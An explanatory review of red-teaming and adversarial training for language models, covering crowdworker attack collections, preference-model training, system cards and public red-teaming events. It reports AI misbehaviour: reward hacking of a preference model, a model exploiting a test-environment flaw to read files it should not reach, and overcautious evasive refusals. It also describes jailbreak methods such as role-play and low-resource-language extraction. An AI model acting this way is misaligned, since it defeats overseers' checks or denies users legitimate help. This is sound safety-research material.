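GPT-Red then supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of a set of attacks and kept the more successful half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each type of task and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model uses tools to work on software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out test, and 89% in the best one. It also resisted all the human-written attacks from a 2025 competition.

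These results are better evidence of general robustness than the earlier studies of small models, because the training attacks left out whole areas. But the attacks in the competition predate GPT-5.6, so they don't show how well people would do if they could adapt their attacks to it. The team compared GPT-5.6 with older OpenAI models, which differ from it in other ways, so adversarial training may not explain all of the improvement.

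Training on adversarial wording is not always necessary. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that control how words in a text influence one another. A version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% for one trained on plain requests, human-written attacks and machine-optimised attacks together. A version trained only on human-written attacks rejected 98.3%, but wrongly refused harmless requests slightly more often. Perhaps the underlying model could already recognise harmful requests in unusual wording, and the defence only had to make it refuse them.

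Variety in attack examples seems to matter where safety training has gaps. *AutoRed* (2025) found that human red-teaming prompts mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, while one collection of rare prompt types did much better, possibly because safety training seldom includes them. *Active Attacks* (2025) looks for such gaps automatically by periodically retraining the target model during the search. A few retraining stages uncovered many types of attack, and the retrained model followed ordinary instructions about as well as before.

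### Where the findings agree

The results of the two main studies of small models are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Kaushik and colleagues ran one round of data collection, with about three questions per passage in the BERT sets, and found that training on standard data gave better results on outside tests. Wallace and colleagues also found standard data better in the early rounds. Adversarial data gave better results only after several rounds of retraining, when the model had seen hundreds of examples about each passage. Even then, the advantage appeared only on tests about those passages.

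A small adversarial dataset is therefore a poor replacement for ordinary data if the model will mostly face ordinary inputs. It is more useful as an addition, provided that people have checked the labels and the developers keep failed attacks as well as successful ones. When collection continues for many rounds, retraining the target model or using several target models helps stop the attacks from becoming too similar.

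Adversarial data helps most reliably when the test resembles the attacks in the training set. It is therefore most useful for a chat model or an agent that will face deliberate attacks after release, as long as the training attacks are varied enough to resemble those attacks.

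## Red-teaming chat models for harmful replies

A program can grade a question-answering model by comparing its answers with reference answers. But there is no reference reply when someone asks a chat model for help getting revenge on a neighbour. The model might refuse, make a joke, suggest talking to the neighbour, or help, and it could word each of these in many ways. Someone has to read the reply and judge whether it is harmful, and reasonable people often disagree.

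A chat model can also fail in more ways than an inference model, which can only choose a wrong label. It might insult someone, invent medical advice or help with a fraud, and Ganguli and colleagues call the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". The training data for the models they tested included Python code, but none of the attacks asked for harmful code, perhaps because the instructions didn't mention it. If attackers report few successes, the model may be safe, or the attackers may not have tried the requests it handles badly.

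### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

Dinan and colleagues had paid people to write offensive messages that a classifier would miss. Some of the same researchers at Facebook then applied the method to chatbots. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to make it say something offensive.

Each conversation ran for 14 messages, and the worker attacking the bot wrote the first. After each bot reply, the attacker estimated how many people would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or at least half. At least three other workers later labelled each message as safe, hate speech, a personal attack, profanity or otherwise offensive. A reply counted as unsafe if the attacker thought at least half the population would object, or if at least half of all its raters marked it unsafe.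 The researchers gave the attacker's rating extra weight because attackers are usually more engaged in the conversation than people who only read it, but this also lets someone who is trying to provoke the bot decide alone that they succeeded.

The workers produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. Bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of safe ones.

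Many workers began with swearing, which existing classifiers already caught. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. Workers then wrote fewer offensive messages and drew out more unsafe replies. In a statistical model that controlled for the workers' experience and the bot they faced, the odds of an unsafe reply doubled according to the workers' own ratings, but rose by only about a fifth according to outside raters.

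Each further message an attacker sent in a conversation also raised the odds of an unsafe reply, as judged by outside raters, by about 15%. Xu and colleagues think the workers were discovering the weaknesses of the particular bot they were talking to. A test that stops after one or two messages would miss this.

### Making the chatbots safer

The researchers trained a classifier on the conversations and older data that included the messages from Dinan and colleagues. They added it to BlenderBot, then a leading open chatbot, to check both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If the classifier flags either, the system discards the draft and changes the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics.

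The researchers also tried to build the same behaviour into the chatbot. They ran a classifier on its training conversations, replaced the reply with a change of subject wherever the classifier flagged a message or reply, and trained the chatbot on the edited conversations. This chatbot needs no classifier after release, so nobody can make it unsafe by removing one. Deleting the offensive conversations instead would have left the chatbot with no examples of abuse to learn from, and these models often copied what the user had just written.

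To compare the systems, Xu and colleagues had each one reply to the same 180 conversations from the adversarial collection, and human raters judged the replies.

| System | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% |
| BlenderBot with an older classifier from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% |
| BlenderBot with a new classifier trained on older data | 87.2% |
| BlenderBot with a classifier also trained on the adversarial conversations | 94.4% |
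| BlenderBot trained to change the subject, without a classifier | 78.3% |

Adding the adversarial conversations to the classifier's training data raised the number of safe replies from 157 to 170 out of 180. In ordinary chat, the system changed the subject 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% when the new classifier was trained without them. People found the system about as engaging as BlenderBot alone.

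However, the 180 conversations came from attacks on other versions of the chatbot, and nobody attacked the improved system live. As in question answering, the gain may not carry over fully to new attacks. The best system could still fail on a harmless question. When a user asked whether it had a least favourite country, it replied that it lived in the US and hated it there.

"Safe" in this study mostly meant inoffensive. A longer version of the paper, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), also covered conversations about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex. A safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of these messages, but a chatbot's medical advice can be polite and still do harm if it is wrong. Adding a second classifier to avoid these topics raised the best score from 94.4% to 96.6%, but the system then changed the subject in 4.8% of ordinary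 exchanges.

### The Anthropic experiment

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Ganguli and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 324 US crowdworkers, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. They asked the workers to "make the AI behave badly" in an open-ended conversation. Workers saw a short list of example topics but could choose others. The researchers asked them to avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per conversation, and briefly write down what they planned to try. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective, and let the workers decide what counted.

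At each turn, the assistant offered two replies, and the conversation continued from the one the worker chose as more harmful. This gave the worker two chances to get a harmful reply and gave the researchers a pair of replies labeled by which was worse. Most conversations had one to four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Ratings clustered at the two extremes, and workers reported succeeding about 35% of the time.

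A program assigned workers at random to 12 models, and the workers did not know which one they were attacking. The models were of four types, each in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Of the 38,961 attacks, 17,739 were against one model, whose conversations supplied the training data for the safety measures. Each of the other models received between 1,151 and 3,081 attacks.

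Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. Crowdworker pay totaled at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised the full cost at least tenfold.

The researchers also took steps to protect people from distressing material. Attackers could avoid any topic, and reviewers of other people's attacks could preview a conversation and skip it. In 49 survey responses from reviewers, the average rating for feeling "upset" was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is encouraging, but the responses were voluntary and came from only 15 people.

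### From choices to a score

The pairs of replies were used to train a preference model, a language model adapted to produce a single number for a reply instead of more text. Training raises the score of the reply that the worker passed over, because it was the less harmful one, and lowers the score of the reply the worker chose. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, who describe the training in detail, give the link between scores and choices. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people will prefer A is

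P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 and B scores −1, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. The score therefore predicts crowdworkers' choices and will reproduce any blind spots they share.

The preference model also learned from separate conversations in which people asked for ordinary help and chose the better reply. Both kinds of data were necessary because a model trained only on attacks did much worse than chance at picking out helpful replies, and one trained only on requests for help did equally badly at picking out harmless ones.

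Rejection sampling uses the score when the model replies. The system generates 16 replies, scores them all and shows the two best. The underlying model doesn't change, but it has to generate 16 times as much text each turn.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the score during training. The model writes replies, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The full reward is

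r_total = r − λD

where r is the preference score, D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the size of the penalty for moving. Bai and colleagues used a λ of 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. After this training, the model can write a single reply, so the extra computing happens once, before release.

In both methods, a model can get a high score because of an error in the preference model. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They used one to train the chat model and the other to check it. Scores from the two preference models rose together at first, but later the one used for training gave higher scores, which suggests that the chat model was exploiting that preference model's quirks. Larger preference models were harder to exploit.

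### Which models were hardest to attack

Ganguli and colleagues used two measures: the attackers' self-ratings and the preference model's score for the assistant's worst reply in each conversation. The table summarises the results by score.

| Model type | Safety measure | Effect of greater size | Difficulty of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None; the model sees one sample conversation | None | Lowest |
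| Prompted | The model sees 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest, harmless assistant | None | About the same as plain |
| Rejection sampling | The system picks the best-scoring replies of 16 | None | Highest |
| Reinforcement learning | The model trains to raise its score | Harder to attack | Level with rejection sampling at the largest size |

Prompting had looked effective in the company's earlier tests, which used a fixed set of prompts, but it made no clear difference against people who adapted their messages. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial.

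The study's best-known result, that only the reinforcement-learning models became harder to attack as they grew, appears only in the preference scores. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The scores are also a questionable measure for the reinforcement-learning models because these were trained to maximise that kind of score, as the researchers point out. Each was trained with a preference model of its own size, so the larger ones also learned from a better preference model. The trend in the scores may therefore overstate how much safer the larger models would have seemed to a person.

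The comparison does not seem to depend on who attacked which model. The main results held when the researchers adjusted for each worker's skill, the platform they came from and how harmful their plan was. But the averages don't show rare failures, and many conversations scored very low even with the two stronger safety measures.

### Safe but evasive

Rejection sampling made models hard to attack partly because it favoured evasive replies. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is rarely the more harmful of two, so it scores well even if the model understands little of the request.

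The same problem affected reinforcement learning. Early in the work by Bai and colleagues, many models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers attribute this to how they collected the attacks. Workers always continued from the worse reply, so conversations deteriorated and the data contained few examples of handling a harmful request well. As a result, models learned what to avoid but not what to do instead. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

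Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. They recommended that others have workers continue from the better reply. However, attackers who can't follow up a bad reply will explore the model's weaknesses less thoroughly.

### How far people agree on success

To find out whether other people shared the attackers' view of their success, Ganguli and colleagues took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest reinforcement-learning model. Three reviewers rated each one on the same scale from 0 to 4. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

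κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is how often two raters of the same attack agree, and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32. Some of the disagreement was only about degree, and when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and lower ratings as failure, kappa rose to 0.49.

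To see how much disagreement a kappa of 0.49 leaves, suppose raters call 35% of attacks successful, in line with the self-ratings for the whole dataset. Two raters would then agree by chance 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). The kappa implies that they actually agree about 77% of the time, mostly about failures. If one rater calls an attack successful, a second will agree only about two times in three.

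Agreement among the three reviewers alone was slightly higher, at up to 0.55, so attackers seem to judge their own work a little differently from reviewers. Xu and colleagues had found similar agreement, 0.53 on a related measure, about whether a message was offensive. They used only annotators in the US and warn that a majority vote can overlook what offends a minority.

Low agreement between raters matters less for averages than for single conversations. Over a thousand attacks, random differences between raters largely cancel out, so a clear gap between two models can still be informative. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, or a difference in standards between two studies. If attacks succeed 35% of the time in one study and 20% in another, the difference may be due to the raters as much as the models.

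The same applies to the training data. Bai and colleagues judged about 320 pairs of replies, taken from both the attacks and the ordinary conversations, and agreed with the crowdworkers' choices on only about 63% of them, where chance is 50%. The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, presumably because it had averaged out some of the noise in individual choices.

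### Human red-teaming at AI companies today

Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether their crowdworkers knew enough to judge technical answers about weapons or drugs, and suggested bringing in specialist organisations. Developers now rely much more on experts and outside testers, and describe this work mainly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, described outside red-teamers who explored the model's abilities, looked for new risks and tested safeguards during development. They covered set categories of harm, including violence and self-harm, whereas the crowdworkers of 2022 had chosen their own topics. A November 2025 comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, titled *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, listed open-ended biological, radiological and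 nuclear tests led by specialists. It also reported that Meta had used expert-designed evaluations for Llama 4.

People now work alongside large automated searches. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts and external testers, and spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. When somebody reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, fixes the weakness and tests again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which shows whether known weaknesses have returned. It also added new rounds of automated attacks.

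Anthropic's cards show a similar mixture. The card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, has separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and election integrity. For agents, it covers external red-teaming and a live bug bounty, which pays people who find working attacks, much as Adversarial NLI paid a bonus for verified errors.

Red-teamers now often target a model together with the safeguards around it. In Claude Fable 5, classifiers look for requests involving cybersecurity and pass them to an older, less capable model. Anthropic reports both internal and external red-teaming of these safeguards. Xu and colleagues similarly placed a classifier around BlenderBot, but their system changed the subject instead of switching to a weaker model.

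Developers publish many red-teaming results but much less of the raw data. Ganguli and colleagues released their conversations, along with the self-ratings, preference scores and an anonymous number for each attacker, so that others could reanalyse them, partly because they thought companies had strong reasons to keep such findings private. A current card mostly contains scores, summaries and selected incidents. For example, Anthropic discloses that an outside partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach, which the company rated low severity.

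That card is more than 200 pages long, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, but its length doesn't ensure that outsiders can check its conclusions. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that these documents have become the public account of a model's risks, even when the company keeps the evidence that matters most for decisions private. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. These commitments matter because auditors can see information that isn't in the card.

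It is difficult to compare companies using their published figures. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compares Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 96% of prompt injections during tool use with an outside test in which about 20% of injections worked on GPT-5. The article treats the gap as a sign that Anthropic's model was better protected. It may have been, but the figures are weak evidence because the attacks, testers and measures all differed.

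Comparisons within one company can also mislead. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red-teaming, and refuses fewer harmless requests. The drop in refusals is reassuring, since a model could do well on attacks by refusing everything. But the safety improvement depends on how OpenAI chose the difficult requests. If it picked them because GPT-5.6 Sol had handled them badly, almost any new model would look better.

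## Why crowd-sourced attack collections are unstructured and uneven

The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's models had no list of harms to work through, and researchers still reuse their 38,961 conversations. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or reuse attack datasets, and described the work of creating them as "highly open-ended and unstructured". The Anthropic collection is a good example of how this lack of structure affects a dataset's contents, because its makers documented it unusually well.

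### The 1,000 attacks with tags

Ganguli and colleagues worked out what the attacks were about only after collecting them. They asked reviewers to tag the topics of the same 1,000 conversations they used to measure agreement about success. Each reviewer could apply up to two of 20 tags to a conversation. Three people reviewed each one, which is presumably why some conversations in the released data have up to six tags. The researchers based the tags on published taxonomies of harm, industry rules for content moderation, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations, so the categories came partly from the attacks.

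The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying or cheating), and bullying and harassment. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were much rarer. The reviewers also often used the tag "Other". Ganguli and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to cover everything people try.

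The tagged conversations make up 2.6% of the collection. Half of them are attacks on the largest reinforcement-learning model, which received only 8% of all attacks, and ten models have no tagged conversations. Since a program assigned workers to models at random, the sample is probably still a fair guide to the common topics, but it is a poor guide to the rare ones. A topic that accounts for 1% of the attacks would appear about ten times in the sample and about 390 times in the whole collection, so about 380 of those attacks would be untagged.

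Later descriptions tend to omit this distinction. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection as 38,961 attacks "spanning twenty categories". This could easily mislead a reader into thinking that every attack has a category, or that the original researchers set out to collect examples of each. According to the documentation released with the data, the collection does not cover all possible harms.

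To map the whole collection, the researchers used a language model to convert each conversation into a list of numbers, then plotted the results so that similar conversations lay close together. One cluster contained 916 attempts to obtain personal information, 2.4% of the total. Other small clusters involved animal abuse and subtle ways of getting misinformation. Before releasing the data, the researchers ran a program to remove conversations that seemed to contain real addresses, phone numbers or identity numbers, so the public version probably has too few successful attempts to obtain personal information.

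### Topics left to the attackers

Ganguli and colleagues instructed workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for upsetting material. They adopted this rule to protect the workers, after interviewing people who had dealt with harmful content at large technology companies. The rule was reasonable, but it probably reduced coverage of child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation, which many people would rather not write about for a few dollars.

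The wording of the task may have mattered as much. The workers' task was to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and three of the five most common tags (discrimination, hate speech and bullying) are close to what most people mean by "obnoxious" and "offensive".

The workers also had a good deal in common. All were in the United States. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25, two were 65 or older, and one was Hispanic. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether workers' backgrounds affected the attacks they tried.

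Ganguli and colleagues defend the open instructions by arguing that prescribing topics would have limited the workers' creativity, though they admit it is "unclear how to strike the right balance". The map gives their argument some support, since the researchers had not expected the clusters on animal abuse and subtle misinformation, and a list drawn up in advance might have missed both. The frequent use of "Other" also supports it. But nobody given the open instructions asked for harmful code. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches, with a taxonomy to make sure people attack the known harms and some freedom to find new ones.

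### Pay by the conversation

Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers for each set of five conversations, regardless of their content, so the quickest way to earn more was to write attacks that needed little thought. Some workers used a template that asked for an insulting term for a certain group, beginning with a certain letter. With 26 letters and ten groups, this template could produce 260 attacks. Annotators in Vidgen and colleagues' hate-speech project also used templates until the researchers banned them. Ganguli and colleagues kept the templated attacks in their dataset and noted that many are redundant.

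The professionals Anthropic interviewed had recommended paying for time rather than output, mainly to reduce stress. Anthropic paid the reviewers and the few attackers from Upwork this way, at a rate of at least $20 an hour, but not the much larger group of attackers from Mechanical Turk.

About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 people, who averaged roughly 620 attacks each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. If one of the 50 had a favourite subject, the collection could contain hundreds of attacks about it. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for differences between workers when they compared the models, but anyone who trains or tests on the data still gets the same mixture of topics.

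This kind of concentration is common where people can make as many attempts as they like. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses attacks on Crucible, a website with security challenges for language models. The median user made 18 attempts and the most active made 37,698, more than a sixth of the roughly 214,000 attempts implied by the reported success rate. Some users automate their attacks, which makes the imbalance larger than it would be if everyone typed them.

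### What attackers know

Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their workers could judge technical answers, and a worker who can't may rate a failed attack as successful. The researchers suggested letting workers indicate when judging an attack requires expertise. Without a measure like this, a collection's specialist topics have less reliable success ratings as well as fewer attacks.

Lack of knowledge also limits the methods that people try. When Anthropic's staff attacked the models informally, they found that the reinforcement-learning model would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a malevolent character. The released collection contains no attacks of this type. The staff may have had a better idea of where to look because they knew how the company had trained the model, and this attack exploits the model's tendency to help. Experts can also add whole topics. Ganguli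 and colleagues note that their data has no category for copyright and trademarks, which specialists examined when they tested OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2.

### Returning to what works

People who see the result of each attempt tend to repeat whatever succeeded. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, observed this at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers also wanted creative ideas, so they gave little direction. According to its documentation, OLMo was designed for all common uses of a language model, so participants could have reported almost any kind of problem. The vast majority of the 200 reports concerned a single claim, that the system filtered out harmful content.

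McGregor and colleagues think this is to be expected from hackers, who like to get around controls. But while judging the reports, they discovered that the organisers had set up the filter more permissively than intended, which made it easier to bypass. The reports therefore reflect both the participants' interests and a mistake in the set-up, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

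The prizes changed what people submitted within a day. At first the judges wanted evidence of a systematic flaw and rejected single prompts that had worked once. To keep people motivated, they then offered $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. So many jailbreaks arrived that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer who had relied on jailbreaks then learned to demonstrate general failures, and finished with $2,350 of the $7,400 paid out. The bonus in the randomized study by Kaushik and colleagues had also changed the kinds of questions people wrote.

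Workers in the Anthropic experiment, who got the same pay whether or not an attack worked, seem to have been less drawn to easy successes. Of the five most common topics, non-violent unethical behaviour had a relatively high success rate but ranked only fourth. Requests for advice on committing violence also seemed to work better than attempts to get offensive language. Habit and the wording of the task probably shaped that collection more than the models' weak points did.

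Neither influence has much to do with the harm a model causes in use. Hate speech may be common in a collection because it comes to mind easily, the target model was bad at avoiding it, or a few busy workers kept asking for it. Its frequency in the collection doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter it, or how serious it is compared with a rarer topic such as self-harm.

Programs can also keep repeating an attack that works. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier to decide whether the replies were offensive. When they prompted the first model for a list of questions to ask someone, 3.7% of its 500,000 questions drew an offensive reply. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for offensive replies and a penalty for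 moving too far from its starting point. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of its questions drew offensive replies, but 78% contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A stronger penalty made the questions more varied but less successful.

### Attacks built on earlier attacks

Automated red-teaming could in principle avoid the habits of crowdworkers. In the method of Perez and colleagues, a program wrote 500,000 questions without seeing any examples written by people. Ganguli and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the method as building on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the collection in which people had provoked Facebook's chatbots. Perez and colleagues did train their classifier on that collection, turn 20 of its offensive questions into templates for testing how the chatbot talks about different groups, and use some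 of its conversations as examples when generating whole dialogues.

The classifier probably matters most. A question, however original, counted as a success only if the reply resembled something the earlier raters had found offensive. Since "safe" in that collection mostly meant inoffensive, the classifier would usually have missed other kinds of harm. Later work can therefore adopt a collection's definition of harm without copying its attacks.

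The program did find things that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that Perez and colleagues listed as most likely to signal an offensive answer, 37 did not appear anywhere in the older collection. Opening questions written by people were also more often offensive (36%) than those from the simply prompted model (2.3%) or the model after reinforcement learning (at most 19%).

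Perez and colleagues had to look for other kinds of harm deliberately. They searched the replies for text copied from the training data and found 1,709 cases. When they had the program write 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers, 3,206 replies contained one, and some of the numbers were real. They also warn that a language model writes about some topics more often than others. They generated a very large number of questions partly to make unusual topics more likely to appear.

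Wang and colleagues describe a dataset derived more directly from earlier attacks. Another research team picked 16 attacks from the Anthropic collection to cover 17 of its tags, and added 16 prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The team used samples of these 32 to prompt GPT-4 for 500 more, then removed duplicates and kept only the prompts that both GPT-4 and Claude refused, which left 317. These new prompts were therefore likely to resemble the 32 originals.

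Reuse like this can spread the gaps in one dataset to others. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners often repurpose existing material. Citing earlier research, they add that most datasets use English prompts and come from institutions in richer countries, and that red-teaming favours risks that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused public controversy.

### Public red-teaming events

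The largest public event suggests that replacing open instructions with a list of topics does not fully solve the problem. At DEF CON in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked models from eight organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, each person had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible, and the three highest scorers won graphics cards worth about $4,500 each. The organisers had based the challenges on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

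Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the number of conversations for each challenge. The most popular challenge, extracting a hidden credit card number, had 2,350 and the least popular had 191, whereas an even split would have given each 832. People saw the challenges in random order, so position on the screen can't explain the difference. The table compares some of these totals with the share of submissions that the judges accepted, which ITPro Today reported from the organisers' later analysis.

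| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card number and network access (two challenges) | 3,728 | Over 50% |
| Faulty mathematics | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented places | 1,069 | 61% |
| Claims that some groups are worth less | 773 | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
| False information about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrection in favour of a minority | 191 | 40% |

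The challenges with the highest success rates were popular, but success rates don't fully explain popularity. False legal information was easier to obtain than a claim that some groups are worth less, yet it received far fewer conversations. People may have avoided challenges that took more work. The five challenges that required false information the judges could check on Wikipedia, including the legal one, averaged 511 conversations, compared with 932 for the other sixteen. The overcorrection challenge required people to compare at least two replies to show that the model treated a majority and a minority differently, whereas a leaked card number is obvious at once. These figures count conversations rather than people, so some of the high ones may come from repeated failures by the same person.

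The list also had gaps. No challenge dealt with self-harm, weapons or drugs, although two on prompt injection accepted any harmful reply. The data is also difficult for researchers to reuse. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints parts of the organisers' report, the data does not identify which company's model wrote each reply, and the models ranged from research versions with little safety training to products with extra filters.

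An event in Singapore in November 2024 produced a more even distribution. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from IMDA, the government's digital agency, describes how 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, tested four models for cultural bias. Before the event, the experts discussed which biases mattered most in their countries. Indian participants asked to include caste, South Koreans physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants bias against younger people. The organisers settled on four shared categories and a fifth for country-specific biases.

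Teams also earned bonus points for breadth: one bonus for succeeding in at least four of the five categories, another for each category with five successes, and a third for every ten attacks that did not repeat earlier ones. In the English part, participants submitted 218 conversations on gender, 207 on race, religion or ethnicity, 180 on geography or national identity, 145 on socio-economic status and 79 on biases specific to a country. The part in regional languages had a similar pattern, from 352 conversations on gender down to 119 in the smallest category.

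The largest English category was 1.3 times as large as it would have been in an even split, compared with 2.8 times at DEF CON in 2023. The bonus for breadth probably helped, but five categories are easier to balance than 21, and nobody ran the same event without the bonus. The scoring also affected the form of the attacks. IMDA wanted short prompts for a future benchmark, so it gave three points for a success that took one prompt and only one point for a success that took three. Of the successes, 86.1% took a single prompt. The collection is therefore of little use for studying attacks that develop over a conversation, and the only harm it covers is bias.

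| Event | Participants | Target | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | Models from eight organisations | 21 set challenges |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 | OLMo with a safety filter | Open |
| Singapore 2024, in person | 54 | Four models | Five categories of bias |
| Singapore 2026 | Over 80 | Simulated apps | Seven challenges on data leaks |

Some newer events have focused on one risk. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps; a full report was planned for later that year. One participant needed more than an hour to get the data in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately, a weakness that English-only attackers would have missed.

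Concentrating on one risk also makes the results easier to publish. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) presents chats from a contest on prompt injection. The organisers released all the chats because they thought such a narrow dataset carried very little risk. Releasing a collection of successful attacks about weapons would be much harder to justify, so the attacks that outsiders can study may be milder, on average, than the ones people have found.

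## Measuring how unevenly attack collections cover harms

The coverage of two attack collections is hard to compare when each has its own list of topics, or when most of the attacks have no topic label, as in the Anthropic collection. Researchers have tried sorting prompts from several collections into one shared taxonomy, using a program to group prompts with similar meanings, and reviewing the datasets and their documentation by hand.

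### Sorting prompts into a shared taxonomy

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench* to test whether chat models refuse unsafe requests, and began by checking what earlier tests covered. They combined the categories of ten existing datasets and split up the vague ones. "Illegal activities", for example, became fraud, animal-related crimes and several others. GPT-4 then sorted 3,656 prompts from the ten datasets into the new categories, and was told to choose "Others" whenever it was unsure. People read the prompts in "Others" to decide whether to add another category.

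The ten datasets had many prompts about hacking, fraud, sexually explicit content and social stereotypes, but few about self-harm, exposing personal information and crimes involving animals. They had about three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. Self-harm and animal abuse were also rare in the Anthropic collection, which was written by crowdworkers, while most of the ten were written by researchers or language models. The shortage therefore can't come only from the way Anthropic recruited and paid its workers.

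The published *SORRY-Bench* scores are based on 44 categories with ten prompts each, although the abstract gives 45 categories and 450 prompts. The detailed list has only 44 categories, and number 45 in GPT-4's instructions is "Others". The scores also fit 440 prompts better than 450. Claude 2.1, for instance, complied with 5.23% of the requests, which is 23 out of 440 but not a whole number out of 450.

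To build this balanced set, nine students and researchers took about five categories each. They reused and edited earlier prompts where they could, but after they removed duplicates and poor examples, many categories had fewer than ten left, so they wrote most of the prompts themselves. Earlier datasets had also been uneven in style, and one well-known dataset consisted entirely of commands, with no questions. Xie and colleagues therefore reworded every prompt in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and other languages.

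### What a shared taxonomy can hide

The counts depend on the classifier, so researchers should check its labels. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which maps benchmark questions onto a taxonomy based on the EU's AI Act, shows one way to do this. Before relying on a language model to classify the questions, the researchers had experts label a sample of 597, with at least 30 from each benchmark. The experts labelled a fifth of the sample independently of one another to measure their agreement.

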